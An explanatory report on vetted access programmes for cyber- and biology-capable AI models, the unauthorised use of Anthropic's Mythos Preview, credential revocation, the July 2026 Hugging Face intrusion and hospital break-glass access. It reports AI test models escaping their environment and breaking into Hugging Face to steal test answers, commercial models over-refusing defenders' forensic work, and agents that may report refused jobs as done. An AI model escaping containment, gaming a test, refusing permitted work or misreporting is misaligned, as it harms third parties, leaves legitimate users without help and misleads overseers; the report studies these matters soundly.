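| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
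| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue approval alone does not reduce refusals on the newest general models. Defenders who read on 1 September that Blue access to Astra's security skills would follow had some reason to plan on it, but almost three months later Blue alone still did not reduce Astra's refusals. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. It now accepts applications for Red only from organisations, although some individuals may hold it as an exception. An independent researcher therefore cannot apply on her own for reduced refusals on Astra, however well she proves her identity.

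A hospital applies through an account administrator, who submits one application for both ChatGPT and the API. Access is off by default after approval, so the administrator has to enable it for particular staff or projects. In Codex, each user then has to switch Daybreak on for the requests that need it. This arrangement keeps the normal safeguards in place for everyday work, but an approved user who has Daybreak off gets the ordinary refusals and may think they are a mistake. OpenAI publishes no target time for its decisions, so the hospital can't estimate its time to grant even roughly, whereas Anthropic gives a figure of two days for its lowest tier.

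OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, so far only to selected Red organisations, and intends to extend it to the rest. According to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model produced 948 working exploits for known Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research tools. Organisations using the model through the API must also send requests from network addresses on an allow list. This guards against the use of stolen keys, but a team that switches to a backup connection during an intrusion could lock itself out unless it has registered that connection beforehand.

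OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move to another model before then. The help page gives no timetable for suspending an account over suspected misuse.

### The dispute over who gets listed

OpenAI presented its April tiers as an alternative to choosing defenders by hand. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wanted automated checks to replace manual decisions. Axios reported that Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, said no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

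The members OpenAI named two days later nevertheless looked much like Anthropic's. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists 17 companies that had signed up. Eight are banks or asset managers, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and most of the others sell security or network services. Such lists add to the worry that AI companies can now decide which security firms succeed. Axios also observed that selective access lets AI companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous for general release.

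OpenAI replies that it uses objective criteria that small defenders can meet as well as large ones. An unknown researcher can pass an ID check more easily than she could have joined Project Glasswing. But identity is only one factor in OpenAI's decision. The help page also lists risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem". A large vendor can demonstrate that ability much more easily than a hospital can, and no applicant can predict how OpenAI will judge it. The critics are right that OpenAI still does some of the choosing by hand, or at least by criteria that leave room for discretion.

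Small organisations have a different grievance. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief at the company Aisle, argues that defenders need the same skills that the restrictions keep from attackers. Large companies can make up for a missing model with staff and money, but small firms and public bodies can't. A good model might have made up for the staff they lack. Baloo accepts that a capable model can give people years of accumulated knowledge they lack, and that access controls can slow such people down even if they don't stop determined states. She compares the restrictions with the 1990s export controls on cryptography, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, adds that the vetted companies themselves depend on open-source projects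 without corporate defence budgets.

OpenAI has tried to help these groups without approving each of them. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that vetted security vendors could now use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in services for their customers, and that OpenAI was helping to fund Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers deal with flaws found with AI tools. By August, Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike were among the firms that could build the models into their services. OpenAI has also increased its financial support, from $10 million in credits in February to the $1 billion it now offers defenders on its *Daybreak* page.

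These measures address much of the complaint about cost and staff, because a hospital that hires a partner firm can benefit from a model without applying for access itself. The measures don't address the complaint about kingmakers, and the partner programme probably makes that problem worse by giving small organisations a reason to buy from vendors OpenAI has approved.

Others object that a verified identity does not show that a task is authorised. A genuine security professional can still attack a system without its owner's permission. OpenAI's second React prompt, for example, included an address to attack but no evidence of permission. In May the company tied wider access to stronger confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised, but an ID check helps only with the first.

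For the other two, OpenAI relies on promises, monitoring and the model's own behaviour. Users may test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and the company's abuse policy treats exceeding that permission as abuse. OpenAI advises teams to specify which systems and actions are in scope and to enforce those limits with technical settings. It also says on its *GPT‑6 Cyber* page that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set.

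Such training should prevent accidents in which a model strays from a test system to a live one. It offers much less protection against a dishonest insider, because the insider sets the scope. OpenAI could ask the owner of every target to confirm each test, but its published terms mention no such step. Confirmation would also slow down honest users, most of all in an emergency, when a hospital might need an answer within minutes and the software vendor's office is closed.

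### The same design in biology

OpenAI uses a similar design for GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that it launched in April for qualified enterprise customers in the United States and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires that the research have a clear public benefit and that the organisation have proper safety oversight and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with an older model and stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier biology and includes the newest model, which only a limited set of organisations is approved to use. Approval for Discovery doesn't carry over to Research. Laboratories at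 US universities can apply by a separate route that doesn't include the API. These conditions focus more on the institution than the cyber programme does, which checks individuals' ID, and a biologist working alone has no route to access. Another programme loosens access to OpenAI's general models for biological work. Its terms, in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, require the customer to name a person who oversees access and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may then suspend access at its sole discretion, but the terms set no deadline for it to act.

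## Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and the speed of revocation

Anthropic's access list for Claude Mythos Preview may have failed on its first day. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the company announced the model and Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum, whom Anthropic had not approved, had been using the model regularly since launch day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they still had access when Bloomberg published.

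### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through the systems of one of its outside suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the company saw no indication that the activity went beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's systems. The statement doesn't cover when the access began, how many people had it or what they did with it.

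Bloomberg based those details on one unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could reach the model at that time, but it can't show that the access dated from launch day or that the group never asked for an exploit. The same person claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this in its statement.

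If Bloomberg's source is right, the access lasted at least two weeks, but neither the statement nor the April reports give an end date. A week after the first report, IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) advised companies to examine their AI suppliers more closely and noted that the group had used ordinary, well-known techniques.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes a longer extract from Bloomberg's article, explains why ordinary techniques were enough. One member of the group had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor and had permission to use some of them. The group combined that access with information that had already leaked elsewhere to find the new model. The contractor would have passed an identity check because the account was real. The system failed at the next step, where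 it should have refused an account that had no approval for this model.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* places the weakness in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a supplier with valid credentials. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. That seems too broad. Checking every account against a list of those approved for each model would also be an access control, and if it had covered the supplier's systems, knowing where to find the model would not have been enough to use it.

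### The people behind each name

Project Glasswing's list contained about 50 organisations, but any of their employees, contractors, suppliers or programs with a login or key could use the model. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of sharing access or having it stolen, independently of everyone else. With 50 people, the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 5%. With 50 organisations of 40 users each, or 2,000 people, it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and it may be too low for a model this famous. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck compared Anthropic's publicity to a challenge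 in a hacking contest, with unauthorised access as one way to win.

Anthropic's tiers only partly limit this growth. The user caps and named teams apply only to the two higher tiers, while Defense Access, the lowest, covers every user in the organisation on a Team plan. According to Anthropic, administrators can add people or link further cloud accounts without a new application. Anthropic therefore vets the organisation, but the administrator decides who gets access. Requiring a new review for every hire would give Anthropic more control, but a hospital that brought in extra staff during an intrusion would have to wait for each person to be approved.

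### Safer logins and shorter keys

If the true list is long, some credentials on it will leak. The usual remedies make credentials harder to steal and less useful once stolen.

Phishing-resistant login methods, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, would have done little against the forum group, since the contractor's login was genuine and he or she took part willingly. These methods protect against stolen logins. In a common two-step login, the user types a password and then a code from her phone. A criminal can set up a copy of the login page, collect both, and enter them on the real page within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods replace the code with a cryptographic signature. The user's device signs only for the web address where she registered it, so a criminal can't use a fake page to collect a signature that works on the real one.

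Programs can't use a passkey, so developers often give them an API key, a long secret string that the program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the string can use it, and keys often end up in shared code, in log files or on old laptops. If developers replace the key every seven days, a copy found in last month's logs no longer works.

Workload identity federation removes the stored key. Suppose the hospital runs a nightly security check on a cloud server. The cloud provider gives the program a signed statement that identifies it and the account it runs in. The program sends this statement to the AI company, which verifies the provider's signature and compares the details with a rule the hospital's administrator set up. If they match, the company returns a short-lived token, and the program repeats the exchange when it needs another. A thief who copies the hospital's code finds no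 key in it, but one who takes over the server can obtain tokens as the program does until someone removes him.

Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access members must use multi-factor authentication of any kind, and their API keys must expire within seven days. From that date, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and prohibit static or long-lived keys. The setup instructions for Claude Console rule out API keys entirely. Anthropic recommends that members move to workload identity federation now.

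Red Team and Specialized workspaces in the Console must already have API keys turned off. Applicants for both tiers must also attest that they replace their keys every seven days, but Anthropic doesn't explain which keys this covers. A Console workspace that doesn't meet the requirements stays inactive, so a hospital whose nightly check still uses a stored key on 15 December should expect the check to stop. The hospital can at least foresee this interruption and prepare for it.

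### How long a stolen key works

Suppose a thief copies a key at a random moment before it expires and can't renew it. If the key lasts L days, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the average is L/2. A seven-day key stays usable for an average of 3.5 days after the theft. In the worst case, the thief copies the key just after the hospital issues it and has almost the whole week.

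Detection can shorten this. Let d be the number of days from the theft to the moment when someone cuts off the key, and suppose d is less than L. With probability d/L the key expires by itself before the cut-off, after d/2 days on average. Otherwise the thief has it for the full d days. The average exposure is therefore

(d/L)(d/2) + (1 − d/L)d = d − d²/2L

The table applies this to three credentials, assuming revocation takes 15 minutes once someone detects the theft. The one-hour token is the kind a program might get through workload identity federation.

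| Credential | Theft detected after 1 hour | Theft detected after 2 days | Theft never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that never expires | 1 hour 15 minutes | 2 days 15 minutes | No limit |
| Seven-day key | 1 hour 15 minutes | 1.7 days | 3.5 days |
| One-hour token, not renewable by the thief | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Faster revocation helps mainly in the first column, where someone detects the theft after an hour. For the key that never expires, cutting revocation time from 15 minutes to one would remove almost a fifth of the exposure in that case. If detection takes two days, it would save the same 14 minutes out of more than 48 hours, and if nobody notices the theft, it would save nothing.

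Short token lifetimes can cut off a thief even if nobody detects the theft, but only if the thief can't renew the token. The forum group probably could, because a contractor with a valid account can sign in again whenever a session ends. Hourly tokens might have inconvenienced the group without ending its access. Stopping the group required either someone to notice the unauthorised use or a system that never issued that account tokens for Mythos.

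### Ending a session early

Microsoft publishes revocation times for Entra, a sign-in service that many companies use. After a login, Entra issues an access token that by default lasts between 60 and 90 minutes. Services accept the token without checking with Entra. If an administrator disables an account five minutes after login, the person may keep access for more than an hour.

*Continuous access evaluation* closes most of this gap in the services that support it. Entra notifies the service when an administrator disables the account, resets its password or revokes its sessions, or when Entra's risk detection rates the user as high risk. The service then rejects the next request, even if the token hasn't expired, and sends the user's program back to Entra, which checks again whether to issue another token. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response, but warns that the notice can take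 up to 15 minutes. Rules about permitted network locations take effect at once, because the service can check the address of each request itself.

Since the service can end these sessions early, Microsoft lets their tokens last up to 28 hours. Users don't have to renew them as often, but security depends more on detection. A thief who copies a 28-hour token at a random moment can use it for 14 hours on average if he isn't detected or otherwise stopped, compared with less than 40 minutes for an ordinary token.

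Removing someone from a list can also take effect more slowly than disabling their account. Microsoft warns that a change in group membership may take up to a day to reach every service unless the administrator also revokes the person's sessions. Many companies manage permissions through groups, so a tester who changes departments might keep their old access until the next day, whereas a dismissed tester whose account is disabled could lose access within minutes.

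The hospital faces a further delay if its sign-in service and its AI model come from different companies. Disabling an employee's account in Entra stops her from using it to log in to the model again, but it ends a session she already has open only if the AI company receives Entra's signal and acts on it. Anthropic's programme rules don't require the two services to be connected in this way.

### Misuse that looks harmless

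Bloomberg's source said the forum group avoided security-related prompts and tried tasks such as building simple websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If so, monitoring requests for hacking would not have detected the group, because the requests were harmless and the only problem was that the users were unauthorised.

Comparing the accounts that had used Mythos with the list of approved accounts would have had a better chance of detecting the unauthorised use. The operator could do this daily and investigate every mismatch. This requires no judgement about anyone's intentions, and it makes the static list useful for detection as well as for refusal. However, a supplier may send many people's requests through one account. The AI company then sees only the supplier's name, so the supplier has to make the comparison or pass on each user's identity.

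Lindner went further, arguing without evidence that if a random forum could get in, China must already have done so. But if Bloomberg's source is right about the dates and the harmless prompts, the group kept its access for two weeks, and a better-resourced intruder could be just as cautious.

### Cutting off the wrong team

Automatic revocation also interrupts legitimate users. Suppose a company handles 10,000 sessions a day, one of which is stolen, and ends every session that its risk signal flags. If the signal flags 90% of stolen sessions and 1% of legitimate ones, the company will end about 100 legitimate sessions a day and, on most days, the stolen one. More than 99% of the sessions it ends will belong to legitimate users. The signal could still be worth using if each interruption lasts a minute and the thief could do great damage, but it would be hard to defend if each lasted a day.

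A gentler response is to ask for a new login. An honest user can touch her security key and carry on, but a thief who has only a copied token can't. This works less well for an automated task, because nobody is present to respond, and it doesn't stop an insider who has the security key.

Sudden cut-offs have already caused trouble for security teams. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in June when Anthropic disabled its newest models for all users, although a government directive, not an automatic alarm, prompted that decision.

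Restoring access can take longer than removing it. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled Entra account, access typically returns in about 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange email. If someone responding to an intrusion at a hospital had their account disabled because their unusual hours set off an alarm, they could therefore be without email for more than half an hour after a colleague corrected the mistake.

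## Hugging Face's responders blocked during an intrusion

In July 2026 the security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was investigating a break-in by an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out a long series of actions by itself. The team had working accounts with commercial AI providers, but the models refused much of the work.

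### The weekend of 11 July

The agent's recorded actions ran from early on Thursday 9 July to the afternoon of Monday 13 July, according to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agent spent part of that time on other companies' systems. The company says the agent was inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, in a passage excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. About two thirds of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday, according to daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agent collected login credentials and read five datasets before the security team cut off its network access.

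The team then had to work out which credentials the agent had touched, what it had read, and which of its traces were only noise. The log contained more than 17,000 events, so the team used its own AI agents to read it, trying leading commercial models first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this work required submitting real attack commands and exploit code in bulk, and that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

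The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and ran it on its own machines. The team said it finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face disclosed all this on Thursday 16 July without naming the providers. It didn't yet know which model had driven the attack, but said it might have been either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

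On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which it had been testing on a set of hacking tasks. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the usual classifiers. The models escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI's identity checks and access tiers could not have prevented this, because they apply to customers and the models were running inside the company.

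According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. In its announcement the next day, OpenAI said it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme.

Hugging Face published its full post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, highlighted that the models that had refused "a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, a detail missing from the first disclosure.

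### Why the safeguards blocked the defenders

To ask a model what a command in an attack log did, an investigator has to include the command, so the safeguard receives working exploit code, stolen passwords and a request to explain them. An attacker who wants to know why his exploit failed might send the same thing. According to noze, Hugging Face complained that the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same way as launching one. Anthropic's classifiers also examine the files a model reads, as van de Meer found while tracing an ordinary crash, and the files in this investigation consisted largely of attack material.

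Hugging Face also seems to have had no prior approval that would have identified it to the providers. OpenAI approved it only afterwards, and the published accounts of the incident mention no approval from Anthropic. The providers may well have known whose account it was, but that alone did not give Hugging Face permission.

A study from four months earlier suggests that this kind of false block is common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 legitimate prompts that students had written while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. The study counted outright refusals, deflections and uselessly vague answers as refusals.

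| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All prompts | 12.2% |

The zero for log analysis seems inconsistent with Hugging Face's experience. The researchers note that such prompts shared little vocabulary with attacks, whereas Hugging Face was submitting the attack code itself. The contents of a log probably matter more than the name of the task.

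The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the writer was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because they rephrased prompts that had already failed and a model may answer on a second try. Still, there is some reason for a model to discount these claims if it has encountered many attackers posing as security researchers. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages can't be applied to Opus and Fable.

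Refusals do more damage when software sends the requests. A person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may fail silently and report the job as done. Hugging Face grouped the intruder's actions into about 6,280 clusters. If an analysis agent sent one request per cluster and the model refused 18.9% of them, the study's figure for incident response, nearly 1,200 clusters would go unanalyzed. Hugging Face didn't publish its refusal rate, so this only illustrates the possible scale.

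A dynamic rule based on recent conduct might also have flagged the team's account. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in an interview with Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious code "or getting your account flagged" in the middle of an incident. He didn't say that a provider had flagged Hugging Face's account.

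### Two days against a weekend

Anthropic introduced its Defense Access tier, which has a two-day target, in October, after the incident. In mid-July, Hugging Face could have applied only to the earlier single-level programme, which had a target of two business days.

If Hugging Face had applied at noon UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agent's busiest day, two business days would have run to Tuesday, the day after the agent's last action. Under the present target, the answer would have been due at noon on Monday, about two hours before that action, if weekend days count. Anthropic doesn't specify whether they do.

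The team probably didn't know about the intrusion on Saturday, because its Thursday disclosure dated the detection to "earlier this week", which points to Monday at the earliest. An application sent on Monday would have been due an answer on Wednesday under either target. By Thursday, Hugging Face had finished enough of the analysis to publish its main findings. A two-day review is too slow for an analysis that takes hours, even though it would be quick for work planned for the following month.

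Anthropic sometimes beats its target, as it did for the researcher in AppSec Santa. But an approval in July would have solved only part of the problem. The single-level programme didn't cover Fable, so approval wouldn't have affected that model's refusals. noze also lists data theft among the agent's activities on the last day, so parts of the log might have triggered the blocks on bulk data theft, which approval didn't lift. The grant from OpenAI wouldn't have changed how Anthropic's models responded either.

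The team would also have had trouble foreseeing the refusals. The examples of blocked dual-use work that Anthropic published in July didn't include reading the logs of somebody else's attack, and Hugging Face admits it hadn't anticipated the constraint.

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face quickly by comparison, about a day after the two companies realised they were dealing with the same incident and eight days after the agent's last action. This is weak evidence of what other victims can expect, because OpenAI's own models had done the damage and the two companies were already investigating together.

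### What the blocks cost

Nobody has shown that the refusals delayed containment, and most of the evidence suggests that they came too late to do so. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the agent's own logs, which it recovered from an outside server while trying to stop the intrusion, so that part of the analysis could hardly have begun before the team had started responding. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) also places GLM-5.2's work after containment.

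Other accounts make the refusals sound more urgent. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, puts them "in the middle" of the response. Both descriptions may be right, because a response goes on long after the intruder has lost access. Hugging Face could settle the question by publishing when the models refused and when the team switched, but it hasn't.

A known cause of delay came before the analysis. Several of the company's security systems had detected signs of the intrusion, but according to noze, the alerts weren't given enough priority and nobody connected them while the attack was running. A model more willing to help with the later analysis couldn't have changed that.

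The refusals could still have done harm after the agent was gone. A stolen password works until someone replaces it, and log analysis helps identify which ones to replace. The agent had disguised much of its traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets it had handled. The team found the rest by using GLM-5.2 to decode the traffic. Without a second model, the team might have left stolen credentials in use for longer.

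Hugging Face could carry out some of its response without a full analysis. It began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. Lee reports that it also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because stray code from the hacking test was indistinguishable from real intrusion tools. A company that can replace everything suspicious has less need to know exactly what happened, but it will still have to tell customers whether anyone read their data.

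The first disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural, but the models named since then both come from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether another company's models refused too. Hugging Face hasn't published the refused requests, so the public can't judge how close its responders came to asking for a new attack. Its post-mortem is the victim's own account, although OpenAI contributed to it. OpenAI has since brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its understanding of what the models did.

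### Applying before an incident

The simplest lesson is to get approval before an incident. When OpenAI announced its part in the attack, it encouraged other defenders to apply for trusted access and start experimenting with the models. If the hospital applies early, the two-day wait won't delay its response to an attack, and its team can learn beforehand which tasks its access tier actually allows.

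Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Hugging Face. On 21 August it announced plans to expand its verification programme, but didn't present them as a response to the case. Defense Access now offers a category that fits the work of a team in Hugging Face's position, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter some blocks.

Lee thinks approval isn't enough to rely on, writing for SANS that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He says the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a guide for security chiefs that he helped write, reaches the same conclusion. A cautious hospital could apply for approval now, then test the approved model on an old incident log to see where it stops.

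### Keeping an open-weight model ready

Hugging Face advised having a capable model checked and ready to run on one's own infrastructure before an incident. With a self-hosted model, no provider can refuse the work or suspend the account, and the logs, which may contain working passwords, stay inside the company. Because of Anthropic's data-retention rule, a team with an approved account in July might have had to choose between sending working passwords to an outside company and removing them first during an emergency.

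The fallback is harder for most organisations than it was for Hugging Face, which works with such models every day. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters. Hugging Face ran a compressed version that stores most of them in about four bits each. At half a byte per parameter, the model needs roughly 377 gigabytes of memory before it processes any of the log, while an ordinary office computer has perhaps 16 or 32 gigabytes. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether smaller organisations would need a top-end server to defend themselves this way. Another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI machines, would be enough.

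Even at that price, somebody at the hospital has to install the model, keep it updated and know how to use it in the middle of the night. A regional group of hospitals could share one, or a security firm could keep one ready for several clients. Either arrangement needs an agreement on who may see the logs, preferably signed before an incident.

Attackers can use an open-weight model on the same terms as defenders. Delangue accepts this and argues that defenders need equal capabilities because attackers ignore safeguards. Forlini points out that Delangue's business is built around open models and that he has opposed restrictions on them. Delangue's argument is strong for reading logs, because GLM-5.2 did the job and attackers could download it too, so the refusals withheld nothing from them. His argument is weaker for capabilities that no open-weight model yet has, because restricting those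 can still delay attackers.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued more broadly that the safeguards had impaired defence and that American models shouldn't face limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His claim about defence fits the case, at least for the analysis. But in arguing against limits, he leaves out that OpenAI's models broke into another company to cheat on a test after OpenAI had turned down their refusals and removed the classifiers. Hugging Face was more careful than some who cited it. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

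### Recognising forensic work

Providers could also design their safeguards to distinguish investigations from attacks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of its topic or the user's stated purpose. The criteria are how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it.

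Much of Hugging Face's work would probably do well on these criteria. Listing the passwords an intruder touched is routine for defenders and adds little to an attack that has already happened. Decoding a disguised command is less clear-cut, since a criminal who has obtained someone else's attack code may want it explained so he can reuse it. A request to assemble the fragments into a working exploit would be harder to allow without knowing who is asking, even though an investigator might want one to test a fix.

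### Opening access once an incident begins

A provider could instead keep its normal limits and loosen them for a team under attack. This would help organisations that never thought to apply in advance, provided someone other than the team could confirm the emergency. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which could in principle have confirmed it. At a weekend, though, the provider would need a contact who answers within the hour and has the authority to confirm the incident.

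The victim's accounts are also least trustworthy during an intrusion. The agent had stolen several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. If a provider had loosened the safeguards for every Hugging Face account, an intruder with a stolen key to one of them would have gained the same freedom as the investigators. It would be safer to loosen the safeguards only for a new account that the response team opens from a clean machine, and only enough to let the team analyse the attack, not build new exploits.

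## Emergency override in hospitals and risk-scored access in defence

Hospitals had to deal with access rules that blocked emergency responders long before AI companies did. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need a record that the normal rules stop her from opening, and no administrator can list such cases in advance. Military planners had a similar problem with classified documents. Hospitals let clinicians override the restriction and review the access afterwards, while defence researchers proposed calculating a risk for each request. Large logs record how hospital overrides have been used, but there is little evidence of how people behaved under the defence approach, which produced formulas and a prototype.

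### How an emergency override works

Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious man, and the doctor on duty is not on the list of staff who treat him, so the system blocks her from opening his record. She chooses the emergency override, also called break-glass access, and gives a reason from a menu or in her own words. The record opens within seconds. The system logs her name, the patient, the time and the reason, and a reviewer later decides whether the reason was good enough.

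*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a design for a health card that patients carry, lists the same safeguards: a mandatory justification, automatic logging and review after the event. The log is useful only if it records the right person. *Fact sheet 14*, a Norwegian guideline on access control, therefore says the login should establish who had access, which a password shared across a ward would not do.

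The argument for the emergency override is that care is unpredictable. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis by the Norwegian researcher Lillian Røstad, argues that care processes are hard to capture in strict rules, and that in a crisis access to information matters more than privacy. The override nearly eliminates false blocks, and clinicians know in advance that they will get access. But it also admits anyone with an account who is willing to give a false reason, and the only check on them is a review after they have read the record.

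### When the exception becomes routine

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, studied a hospital record system in Norway where staff relied heavily on such exceptions. They found that the exceptions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were chosen from a menu or uninformative.

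A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives rounded figures for what appears to be the same Norwegian study. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users had done so. When overrides are this common, it is hard to pick out an employee who uses one to snoop.

Even at much lower override rates, there would be too many entries to review manually. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), one record system at the University of Michigan's hospitals logged more than four million accesses of all kinds in a week. If only 1% had been overrides and each had taken two minutes to review, the hospitals would have needed 33 full-time reviewers. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation of a fictional hospital system, found that a large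 hospital could not check every override and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

*Explanation-Based Auditing* proposes using software to find a reason for each access, so that people need to examine only the unexplained ones. For example, the software might match a doctor's access to an appointment she had with the patient that day. This leaves fewer accesses to review, but an unexplained access may still be innocent, and an employee could misuse a record that she had a good reason to open.

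Reducing the need for overrides is a better remedy. Røstad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in the log to identify everyday needs that the normal rules had missed. Røstad's thesis then recommends fitting permissions to the care process. For instance, when a ward admits a patient, the system could open his record to that ward's staff without anyone claiming an emergency. The Norwegian simulation suggests that tying access to care decisions would probably make auditing easier, and would save clinicians the time they spend unblocking records for ordinary work.

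### A system where override stayed rare

Australia's national health record, My Health Record, had far fewer overrides. The national audit office (ANAO) reported in 2019 that nine in ten Australians had a record and that 16,400 healthcare organisations used the system. Government News, citing the audit, reported that staff used the override 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019, or about once for every 80 organisations in March. Some of the increase may reflect the larger number of records, because between those months the government began creating one for everyone who didn't opt out.

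The numbers are probably low because clinicians seldom needed the override. It bypasses restrictions that patients choose to set, such as an access code, and most of the time there is no code to bypass. In the Norwegian hospital, by contrast, the normal rules seem to have blocked much ordinary care. The comparison is loose, because My Health Record holds summaries from many providers, while a hospital's own system holds its working notes. Still, it suggests that how well the normal rules fit daily work matters more than how stern the warning on the override screen is.

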